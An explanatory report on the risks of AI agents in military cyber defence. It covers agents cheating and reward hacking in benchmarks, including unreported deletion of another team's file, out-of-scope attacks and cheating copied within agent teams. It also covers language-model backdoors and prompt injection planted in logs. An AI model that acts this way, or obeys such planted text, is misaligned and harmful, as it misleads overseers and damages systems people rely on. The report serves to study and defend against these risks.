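Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).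 Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) are ordinary jobs, and some of the cheating looks like carelessness. In one, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. The deletion freed the space, so the agent had met the literal request. An agent in cyber defence could fail in a similar way if it were told to clear a backlog of alerts and turned off the sensor that produces them.

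In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the concern that such cheating carries over to more serious work. InternetUA describes some support for this from an August 2026 Anthropic study, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But the size of the effect in a military setting is unknown, and no armed force appears to have published a cheating rate for its own agents.

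Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, also can't be assumed to apply to the Army, because the Army's cyber command avoids the leading commercial models and the public does not know which ones it uses instead. US Cyber Command wants operators to be able to switch models, and a switch could turn an agent that almost never cheats into one that cheats half the time. Even 0.8% would matter at scale, because an agent would cheat about eight times in every thousand tasks if that rate carried over to real work.

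Tests on hacking tasks, which are closer to what military agents do, gave less reassuring results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to break into simulated systems and find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. Rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are probably underestimates, since AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

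Some of these models only searched the internet for the answer. Others attacked machines that were not the target, including the one they were running on. An offensive military agent that cheated in this second way would be attacking a system nobody had authorised it to touch. AISI names cyber operations and military decision-making as areas where unintended actions could be very harmful. It found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the details of training matter more. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that developers can reduce cheating without making their models weaker.

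Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the baseline instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but honestly solved only 26.1%, so the pass rate alone overstated their ability. Stricter instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%.

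Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test. Probing those systems is worse for security, so less frequent cheating does not necessarily reduce the risk proportionally.

Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which an OpenAI model had to play chess to show its "ability". The model used a chess program available on the computer in all 20 games. When Hoang specified that the test was about the model's own reasoning, it did not use the program in any of five games. The sample is tiny, but the objection to calling this cheating is fair, because a person might also have thought that the program was allowed. Military orders can be ambiguous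 too, and an agent may interpret them in whichever way lets it finish the task.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

All these tests study one agent at a time, but the Army is planning teams of agents, including a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of them. Agents in a team can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how this affects their behaviour in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which were separate sessions of a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

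Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and explain why. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

Agents working in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, which showed whether each had been accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a cheating program marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same in both cases. An agent's behaviour can change greatly after it is approved for use because the material it reads has changed, even if nobody retrains it.

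Cheating could also begin without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The sentence accurately described the grading, but the agents seem to have taken it as permission to cheat.

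Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A note saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, especially when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record had marked it as accepted.

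Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second programming problem, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

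Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Copying is therefore not inevitable, but it is too early to conclude that one company has solved the problem. Vaid notes that another team found the opposite pattern in older models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

In the experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%) than agents that had not (32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, there was little difference (39% against 32%). Starting a new session may therefore remove much of this effect, at least when the notes do not contain the cheat itself.

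These programming puzzles are very different from a military network. Every puzzle had a faulty test that made honest success impossible, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody knows how often a first cheat would occur in a working team of defensive agents. But such a team would probably share a record of closed alerts, and an alert that one agent had wrongly marked as resolved could serve as an example for the others. The Army's agent teams reportedly check in with people once a day, which would leave hours for a bad example to spread. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this spread, so the Army would have to test the whole team with some bad work already in its records.

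## Why can a system pass its tests and fail on a live network?

A test shows how a system behaves under test conditions. Live networks differ from those conditions and keep changing as staff add machines, vendors update software and attackers try new methods. Distribution shift, the difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets in use, can make a defender fail even if the designers chose the reward well.

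### Moving a defender to another network

Suppose a defender is trained to protect a laptop, a mail server and a database. At each step it receives six numbers, two per machine, that show whether a sensor has detected a suspicious program or connection there, and it picks an action from a numbered list. During training it learns that an alert in the first two positions can wait, because the laptop matters little, and that an alert in the last two is urgent.

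Suppose an administrator installs the same defender on a second network, where the database comes first in the list and a printer comes last. The defender restores the printer at the first sign of trouble and leaves an intruder in the database. No error message appears, because every number the defender receives is valid. A network with a fourth machine would cause a more obvious failure, since the defender has only six inputs.

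Experiments show the same weakness. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) found that just reordering the machines, or changing which ones connect, could badly degrade a learned defender's performance, according to the summary in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*.

Even a change in who moves first can make a trained defender perform much worse. In *SoK*, a survey of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) tested defenders in MiniCAGE, the 13-machine simulator described earlier, where a perfect score is 0. Defenders that had always moved before the attacker in training averaged −17.2 when tested in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Defenders trained in the opposite order fell only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was reversed. It would have been hard to predict from the simulator's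 design which group the reversal would affect more.

Changing the attacker lowered scores even more. Defenders trained against an attacker that heads straight for the key server averaged −19.0 against it, but −104.1 against one that takes over every machine on the way. Training against both attackers improved the second score to −79.2 but worsened the first to −40.2. In a test that mixed the two attackers, defenders trained against both scored −60.2, and those trained against only the first scored −61.4. Varied training limited the worst result here without improving the average much.

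### What simulators leave out

Hicks and colleagues split the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and a real one. The second comes from how designers turn a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards for the agent, and it would remain even if the simulation copied the network perfectly.

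Specialists at a workshop complained about "magic" observations, facts that the simulator knows but no real sensor could report, such as whether an intruder controls a machine. An agent that relies on these facts loses them on a live network. Real defenders see only part of what is happening, often late and mixed with false alarms. Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 40 did not fully deal with missing information, and 27 used environments that were at least partly oversimplified. On average, the papers had 5.8 of the 11 methodological problems that the reviewers looked for, and every paper had at least two.

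Real sensors also record the same event in different formats. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) wrote one simulated ransomware attack as logs in three common formats and gave them to two simple tools with fixed rules. Both tools detected all five stages of the attack in every format. The third format, however, lists a program and its network connection in separate rows. One tool joined the rows and identified the source of all five stages, but the other identified the source of only three. Both tools would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only detection, although a defender needs to know which program to stop. Language-model agents are not limited to fixed inputs, but they still have to interpret unfamiliar logs correctly.

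Many simulators also simplify time by making every action take one step, whereas restoring a real machine may take much longer than blocking a connection. CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition set in 2024 by a defence research partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is more realistic, in that each of its five defenders needs five steps to restore a machine. This created a problem, because if a defender orders a new action while it is still busy, the simulator silently discards the order, and it deducts a point for a discarded restoration just as it does for one that is carried out.

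Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the CAGE 4 challenge in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* and found that its documented observations do not show whether a defender is busy. KEEP, one of the two leading defenders with public code, uses software its designers added to work this out. KEEP usually lost about 190 points per episode, and it lost about 100 more when the researchers switched that check off. Nearly all of the extra loss came from restorations that never happened. On a live network, an agent could also send a command that never takes effect and then act as though it had.

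The audit also tested a harsher attacker, which had the same kinds of action as the standard one but chose the damaging ones more often and kept returning to machines it already controlled. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points, and the other leading defender's from 136 to 843. These roughly sixfold increases occurred even though both attackers were fixed scripts that did not learn.

### A trial with ordinary users

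In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained autonomous defenders in a simulator, then moved them to a 37-machine cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. A cyber range is a practice network of real software on virtual machines. In 134 two-hour episodes, an automated attacker tried to take over machines, sometimes while simulated staff exchanged e-mails, opened files and logged in remotely. Defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network.

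The score added up penalties for machines the attacker had reached and machines the defender had made unavailable. The table shows the average score per episode with simulated staff present. Lower scores are better.

| Defender | Attacker on a direct path | Attacker that explores widely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Follows a hand-written rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, without false or missed alerts in training | 13,205 | 14,270 |
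| Learned, with false and missed alerts in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing was better than any automated defence. The staff's ordinary work set off false alerts, and the agents responded by shutting down or isolating machines that people were using. Costs were 80% higher in episodes with staff than in those without for the agent that had trained with false alerts, and 109% higher for the one that had not. The first agent had trained with a false-alert rate of 1%, but the range produced about 3.3% when staff were present. Some reports also arrived late, and some of the agents' commands were lost in network traffic.

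These results depend on the penalties set in the scenario. Lost service carried a heavy penalty, and the direct attacker captured few valuable machines, so an agent had to be very precise to be worth using. Against the attacker that explored widely, the agent trained with false alerts reduced the total penalty by about a fifth compared with doing nothing, though its results varied a lot. Only five people took part, too few for a firm comparison with human defenders. Still, the trial is better evidence about live networks than a simulator score. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their agents are far from practical use, mainly because of false alerts.

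Their agents did cope with changes in network layout. Removing some machines before an episode made no significant difference, because the agents represented the network as a set of related objects instead of a fixed list.

### Attempts to close the gap

Dudman and Bull (2025), of the British company Riskaware, used a similar idea in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*. Their software represents the network as a graph of machines and the links between them, and condenses it into 70 numbers regardless of the network's size. The agent chooses among five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and ordinary code works out which machine that is. In the earlier example, it would no longer matter whether the database came first or last.

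They tested this in CAGE 4, which has five defended segments. Four contain up to 16 machines each, and the fifth contains up to 48. One trained agent, copied into all five segments, lost an average of 2,048 points over 100 episodes. Standard agents, trained separately for each segment, lost 2,825, and a network with no defence lost 6,650. The copied agent was also less disruptive, acting on 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for the standard agents.

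That is an improvement, but the agent had already trained on all five segments. The test therefore shows that one agent can defend networks of different sizes, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can defend a network it has never seen. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) addresses this problem more directly by training an agent across many layouts and attackers. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also uses graphs, and argues for agents that adapt to new networks partly because retraining is expensive.

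Another approach is to train on real software from the start. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) does this on a test network of eight machines running real web, database and login services. Training there is slow, at about eight minutes per episode, so the agent learns a model that predicts how the network will respond and does most of its practice inside that model. It tries to separate changes caused by its own actions from those caused by ordinary users, and estimates what the attacker will do next.

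After three days of training, FOE-Dreamer lost an average of 48 points per episode against a cautious attacker. Two standard learning methods given the same amount of computation lost 102 and 118, and a hand-written defence lost 138. Against a bolder attacker, FOE-Dreamer lost 38 and the standard methods lost 76 and 84. Isolating a machine took less than a second and rebooting one took two to six, so the agent learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally good. It could not have learned this in a simulator where every step takes the same time.

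When the agent could not tell which attacker it faced, it still sometimes isolated and rebooted machines repeatedly, which disrupted users for no benefit. Both attackers were scripted, and the agent had trained against both. Training also used a record of the attacker's actual actions, which is available on a test network but usually not on a live one. Du and Kiekintveld do not claim that the agent is ready for a production network.

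Hicks and colleagues report that Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme had some success moving an agent from a simulator to real machines, but that the transfer took a great deal of engineering. Rice and colleagues know of no defensive system in everyday use that learned through reinforcement learning how to respond to intrusions. Evaluators therefore have to judge from test networks, and *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed measure of how closely such a network matches a real one. Without that measure, evaluators can't tell how much to discount a good test result.

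### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in another. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

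p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 clean trials, the usual number of episodes in CAGE 4, a tester can rule out a failure rate above about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same assurance takes about 47,000 trials.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict. Security centres handle thousands of alerts a day, and a system that made 5,000 decisions a day would fail about once every two days at that rate. Yet testing for it on a realistic network would take years. An episode on the Swedish range took two and a half hours, including the time for the network to settle, so 30,000 episodes would occupy one copy of the range for more than eight years. With FOE-Dreamer's shorter episodes, run on eight copies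 of its network at once, the same number would take about three weeks.

The trials also have to be independent, and tests of software seldom are. Imagine that the 30,000 trials consist of 100 runs on each of 300 network layouts. If a flaw depends only on the layout, all 100 runs on a given layout pass or fail together. The tester then has 300 independent results, and the upper bound is 1%, a hundred times higher than it seemed. Partial correlation also does a lot of damage. With m runs per layout and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of trials is roughly

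n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of only 0.1 would make the 30,000 trials equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 1 in 900. Testing with new layouts, users and attackers therefore adds more evidence than repeating a familiar scenario.

The bound on the failure rate carries over to live use only if the mix of situations is similar to the test's, and an adaptive opponent can change that mix. Suppose a defensive system misreads a traffic pattern that makes up 1 in 10,000 cases. Against ordinary traffic it will fail about that often. An attacker who discovers the pattern can send it every time, which raises the failure rate for that attacker's traffic to close to 100%. More trials with ordinary traffic would not fix this, although tests by people looking for such patterns might.

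### Testing again after every change

A test result applies only to the version tested. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with the same repaired procedure, changing only the random starting conditions. The three versions lost between 190 and 317 points per episode. Agents trained in the same way showed a similar spread in the reward experiments. The experiments on copied cheating showed that new notes in memory can matter just as much.

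Some of the earlier test evidence still holds after an update. If ordinary code prevents an agent from accessing a certain server, tests of that code remain valid after the agent is retrained. A small update will probably also leave much of the agent's learned behaviour unchanged. But the tester cannot know in advance which behaviour will change, so the old failure bound no longer applies to the new version.

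Regression testing means repeating old tests on a new version of a system to check whether it has lost any abilities. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, for example, researchers gave attackers the new abilities to flood a machine with traffic and to break in by a method that sensors notice 10% of the time instead of 95%. They retrained the defenders against attackers that had learned to use these abilities, then tested them again on the original attackers to check whether the new learning had overwritten the old. The defenders had improved against the new attacks and still held up against the old ones.

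Such comparisons need care because scores also vary by chance. In the CAGE 4 audit, identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 scenarios, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the competition. A tester should run the old and new versions on the same scenarios several times, and check separately for rare, serious failures that an average can hide. Keeping some scenarios secret from the developers also helps. If they retrain the agent until it passes a known set of tests, those tests become part of its training and lose much of their value as evidence.

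Frequent updates make testing harder. To repeat 30,000 eight-minute trials every week, an organisation would need about 25 copies of a network like FOE-Dreamer's running day and night. If an agent changed after every task, the tested version would be out of date before the tests finished. One compromise is to release changes in batches, with quick regression tests for each batch and a fuller evaluation less often. This gives up some of the speed of adaptation that makes a learning system attractive.

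The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires regression tests after software changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work. But the directive exempts cyberspace capabilities, so it does not require these tests for the Army's cyber agents.

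## What can an opponent do to a system that learns?

An opponent can look for cases that a defensive system gets wrong and, if the system is still learning, create new ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST taxonomy of such attacks, classifies them partly by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training and corrupts the data a system learns from. Evasion happens after training, when an attacker disguises activity so that the system misses it. Indirect prompt injection plants instructions in material that a language model reads while it works. An outsider can sometimes attempt all three without first breaking into the defender's computers, because security software reads and learns from traffic that outsiders send.

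### Shifting what counts as normal

Suppose a detector tracks how much data leaves a network each day. Its baseline, the amount it treats as normal, starts at 100 gigabytes (GB), and it raises an alarm when a day's traffic is more than 20% above the baseline. To keep up with legitimate changes, it moves the baseline each day by 10% of the gap between the baseline and that day's traffic:

new baseline = old baseline + 0.1 × (traffic − old baseline)

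An intruder who wants to steal data can add just enough traffic to keep the total 20% above the baseline. This triggers no alarm, and the baseline rises by a tenth of the excess, or 2% a day. After n days it is 100 × 1.02ⁿ, so it doubles in 35 days. The table assumes that staff keep sending 100 GB a day.

| Day | Total traffic (GB) | Stolen data (GB) | Baseline at end of day (GB) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
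| 1 | 120 | 20 | 102 |
| 14 | 155 | 55 | 132 |
| 35 | 235 | 135 | 200 |

The intruder removes about 2,500 GB in those 35 days. If the baseline had stayed at 100 GB, the intruder could have taken at most 20 GB a day without raising an alarm, or 700 GB in all.

One remedy is to keep the original baseline as a fixed reference and raise an alarm when the learned baseline is more than 30% above it, which would happen here on day 14. Another is to prevent the baseline from rising above 110 GB without a person's approval. It would then reach that limit on day 5, and the intruder could never take more than 32 GB a day unnoticed. Limiting only the speed of change is weaker, because at 5% a month the baseline would still double in a little over 14 months.

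Both remedies make the detector less adaptive. If the organisation opens a new office and its traffic grows by 40%, someone has to investigate the increase and approve a new reference. A hurried reviewer who approves whatever the current level is will let the intruder start again from that level.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can push this kind of detector, which depends heavily on how it weights old observations. If the alarm margin is a fixed 20 GB instead of 20%, and old observations fade at a constant rate, as in the example, the attacker gains 2 GB a day and doubles the baseline in 50 days. If the detector instead gives every past day equal weight, each new day shifts the baseline less than the one before. With ten days of records at the start, doubling the baseline would then take the attacker more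 than four years, but the detector would be just as slow to adjust to the new office.

Kloft and Laskov also proved that limiting the attacker's share of traffic and the rate of false alarms can strictly cap the attacker's gain. Ordinary traffic keeps pulling the average back, and if it still moves far enough, ordinary traffic starts to set off false alarms. Their tests on real web traffic agreed with the theory. The limit on the attacker's share may be hard to enforce on a quiet server, though, where an intruder could easily produce most of the traffic.

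Industrial plants have a similar problem because their detectors often retrain on operating data to keep up with gradual changes in sensor readings. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, studies attackers who control a sensor and fake its readings during retraining.

### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The system behaves normally the rest of the time, so it passes its tests. This makes a backdoor harder to notice than a slow shift, which shows up in the baseline.

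*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), a study from the defence company Thales, tested a neural network trained on a public collection of network traffic. The researchers altered a few training examples so that the network would misclassify attacks with a chosen feature, such as unusual timing. For password-guessing attacks, this backdoor worked 28% of the time when they altered 0.001% of the data, 79% at 0.002%, and every time at 0.005%, or one example in 20,000. Accuracy on clean traffic hardly changed.

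To find the trigger, the researchers trained a second model on a small set of trusted data and looked for features that the two models reacted to differently. The poisoned feature came first or second in the reported rankings. They then disabled the parts of the poisoned model most involved in the backdoor and retrained it briefly on clean data. This cut the backdoor's success rate to 3% or less in four of five tests, but left it at 26% in the fifth. The comparison also needs data the defender knows is clean, which may be scarce on a network that an intruder already occupies.

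A detector that keeps learning may learn from the same poisoned example at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that stores a sample of old traffic and mixes it into each round of training, which keeps new learning from overwriting old. The detector learned four successive batches of traffic with 99.9% accuracy. When the researchers switched the labels in the stored sample, accuracy fell to 0.5%, which any operator would notice. When they hid a backdoor in the sample instead, overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but 95% to 100% of the traffic carrying the backdoor's trigger fooled the detector. Both attacks depend on altering the stored sample, so it is worth protecting with ordinary access controls and integrity checks.

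Language models learn from far more data, but this does not necessarily protect them from poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor, planted through poisoned documents, made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

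250 documents might not be enough for today's much larger models, or for a subtler backdoor that ignored one country's malware, and further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors. But an organisation shouldn't assume that a very large training set protects it.

Defenders can reduce the risk by controlling who may add training data, recording where it came from and removing suspicious examples. Crude poisoning usually shows up as a fall in accuracy, but Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. Monitoring incoming traffic for drift is a poor substitute for controlling the training data. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of detectors for internet-connected devices, found no clear overlap between a drift monitor's warnings and the examples that the researchers had mislabelled.

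### Hiding from a trained detector

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious file or connection until the detector classifies it as harmless, while keeping it functional. This requires no access to the training data. With recent methods, an attacker who can submit samples to the detector and see the results often needs fewer than 1,000 attempts, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also practise on a substitute model, because an alteration that evades one model often evades another.

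Real attackers may not need elaborate methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 that attackers had disguised with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images. Researchers have also evaded commercial detectors of malware and of the traffic that controls it, though those demonstrations did not lead to known attacks.

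The best-established defence is adversarial training, which adds disguised examples with their correct labels to the training data. It makes similar disguises less effective, but it usually makes the system somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs and requires a lot of computation. Some defences have mathematical guarantees, but these either cover only limited changes to an input or require too much computation for large networks. Many other defences have failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them, and one research team defeated 13 of them. Hand-written rules are not safer, as the "freepics.exe" signature showed.

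### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A language-model agent that investigates intrusions has to read logs, the records that computers keep of events. Attackers write part of those logs, because a web server may record a requested address or an attempted username exactly as it was typed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore treats logs as an untrusted input. It notes that decoys make the problem worse, because an attacker can leave text on a decoy expecting a defender to read it.

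Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often text planted in logs could manipulate GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They generated artificial logs, planted text in the malicious entries, and asked the model to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. The planted text succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average with no defence, and in 11.8% with the strongest defence, which marked the logs as untrusted and restricted the model to a fixed set of answers.

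Individual results varied widely around the averages. A direct order to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless, but a false claim of authority did so 68% of the time when there was no defence. Summaries were the most vulnerable. One kind of planted text spoiled 96% of them without a defence and 38% with the strongest defence, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down. A manager who read only the summary would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

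Newer models did better in a public competition, but attacks succeeded against all of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, in 41 scenarios such as sorting e-mail or repairing code. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

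Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a real outsider would probably be less likely to succeed on any one attempt. AI companies have also released newer models since. But an outsider can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 140 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

Those scenarios were mostly office and programming work. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) came closer to defensive operations. It gave eight models cloud logs to investigate and tools for running commands, and the test software intercepted the commands. The study tested each model five times on each of 32 planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B ran it in 86.2% of trials. Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything reduced the rate to zero or nearly zero for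 seven of them, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials.

Models that recognised an attack did not always avoid dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 72% of trials, yet in 19% of all trials it ran some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Even with harmless logs, Llama ran commands classed as dangerous in 44% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. The software identified danger by matching patterns in the commands, so it may have counted some reasonable repairs as dangerous.

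Of two filters from major cloud companies that scan incoming text, one caught 1 of 32 instructions planted in a log and the other caught none, although both recognised the same instructions outside a log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, in which cleaning the data according to its structure blocked planted records that had led agents to compromise their own systems. It is unclear whether this defence would work against an attacker who knew about it. Dotterrer and colleagues call prompt injection the foremost unsolved problem in the security of leading models, and cite a 2025 study in which attacks bypassed 12 published defences, with success rates above 90%.

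Shah recommends limiting what an agent can do if it is fooled. An agent that can only read logs can't change a firewall, no matter what the logs contain. If an agent needs to make changes, a person can approve them, or ordinary code can block the most dangerous types of command. These measures work even when nobody detects the planted text. They fit Project Griffin less well, because its agents are supposed to change the network faster than people can. The code also can't block a defensive agent from isolating servers, since that is part of its job.

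### Turning a defence on its owner

Every permission an organisation gives an agent is useful to anyone who can deceive the agent. This is why the Army is worried about filling its network with vulnerable agents, as DefenseScoop reported. The software that connects agents to their tools also exposes them to attack. Dotterrer and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over a shared connection server can influence every agent that uses it.

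An opponent may be able to disable an important system without breaking into it, by deceiving the agent that defends it. For example, an intruder who controls an ordinary laptop could use it to fake evidence that a healthy database server is attacking other machines. The defensive agent, responding reasonably to that evidence, would cut off the server, and everyone who relies on the database would lose access to it. If the agent could also launch counterattacks, faked evidence might lead it to attack the wrong country.

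*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that intruders can drop, delay, replay or fake some of the data that a defence relies on. Innocent events can also mislead a defence. *SecODD* (2026), a paper on setting limits for defensive agents, works through an example in which an approved transfer renames many files. An agent mistakes this for ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files for payment) and isolates a critical server. The paper recommends waiting for two independent signs of ransomware before isolating anything, and suspending the agent's authority if it keeps making the same mistake.

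Isolating a machine can also stop the defender from monitoring it. On the Swedish practice network, Nyberg and colleagues found that blocking a machine stopped its sensors from sending alerts to the agent. An intruder who provoked the block on purpose would be somewhat harder to observe on that machine.

How cautious an agent should be depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that an intrusion is real, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a needless outage. If isolation would prevent the damage entirely, the agent should isolate the server when

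p > F / (F + M)

If a missed intrusion would do 50 times as much harm as an outage, the agent should act once the probability of an intrusion exceeds about 2%. For a server that controls a fuel supply, an outage might do half as much harm as an intrusion, which raises the threshold to 33%. An opponent can easily fake enough evidence to pass a 2% threshold, but has more room to hide a real intrusion under a 33% threshold.

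False alarms can also far outnumber true ones because attacks are rare. If a network has a million events a day, ten of them malicious, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events will raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take analysts about 83 hours a day to check. If an agent isolates a machine after each alarm, the false alarms would cause about 1,000 outages a day.

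Suppose the agent also waits for a second, independent sign that appears in 90% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. Daily outages fall from 1,000 to 10, while missed attacks rise from one to about two. That looks like a very good trade for most networks, although the second missed attack might be the one that does serious damage.

The calculation holds only while the two signs are independent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes checking whether different kinds of records agree before an agent acts, but warns that related sensors may agree and still be wrong. *HunterAgent* (2026) reports a test of an agent that reconstructs attacks. Faked network records lowered the agent's precision (the share of its findings that are correct) by 8.7 percentage points, even though comparison with other records reduced the effect. Two sensors on the same machine offer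 little protection against an intruder who controls it and can fake both. A second sign from equipment outside the intruder's reach offers much more protection.

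## How well can operators understand and supervise these systems?

An operator supervising a defensive agent will want to know what it did, why it did it and what it will do next, but can know one of these without the others. If the agent cuts off a database server, the log may show that it changed a firewall rule but not whether it was reacting to an intruder or to a routine backup. Even an operator who works out that it was the backup can't be sure how the agent will respond to the next backup.

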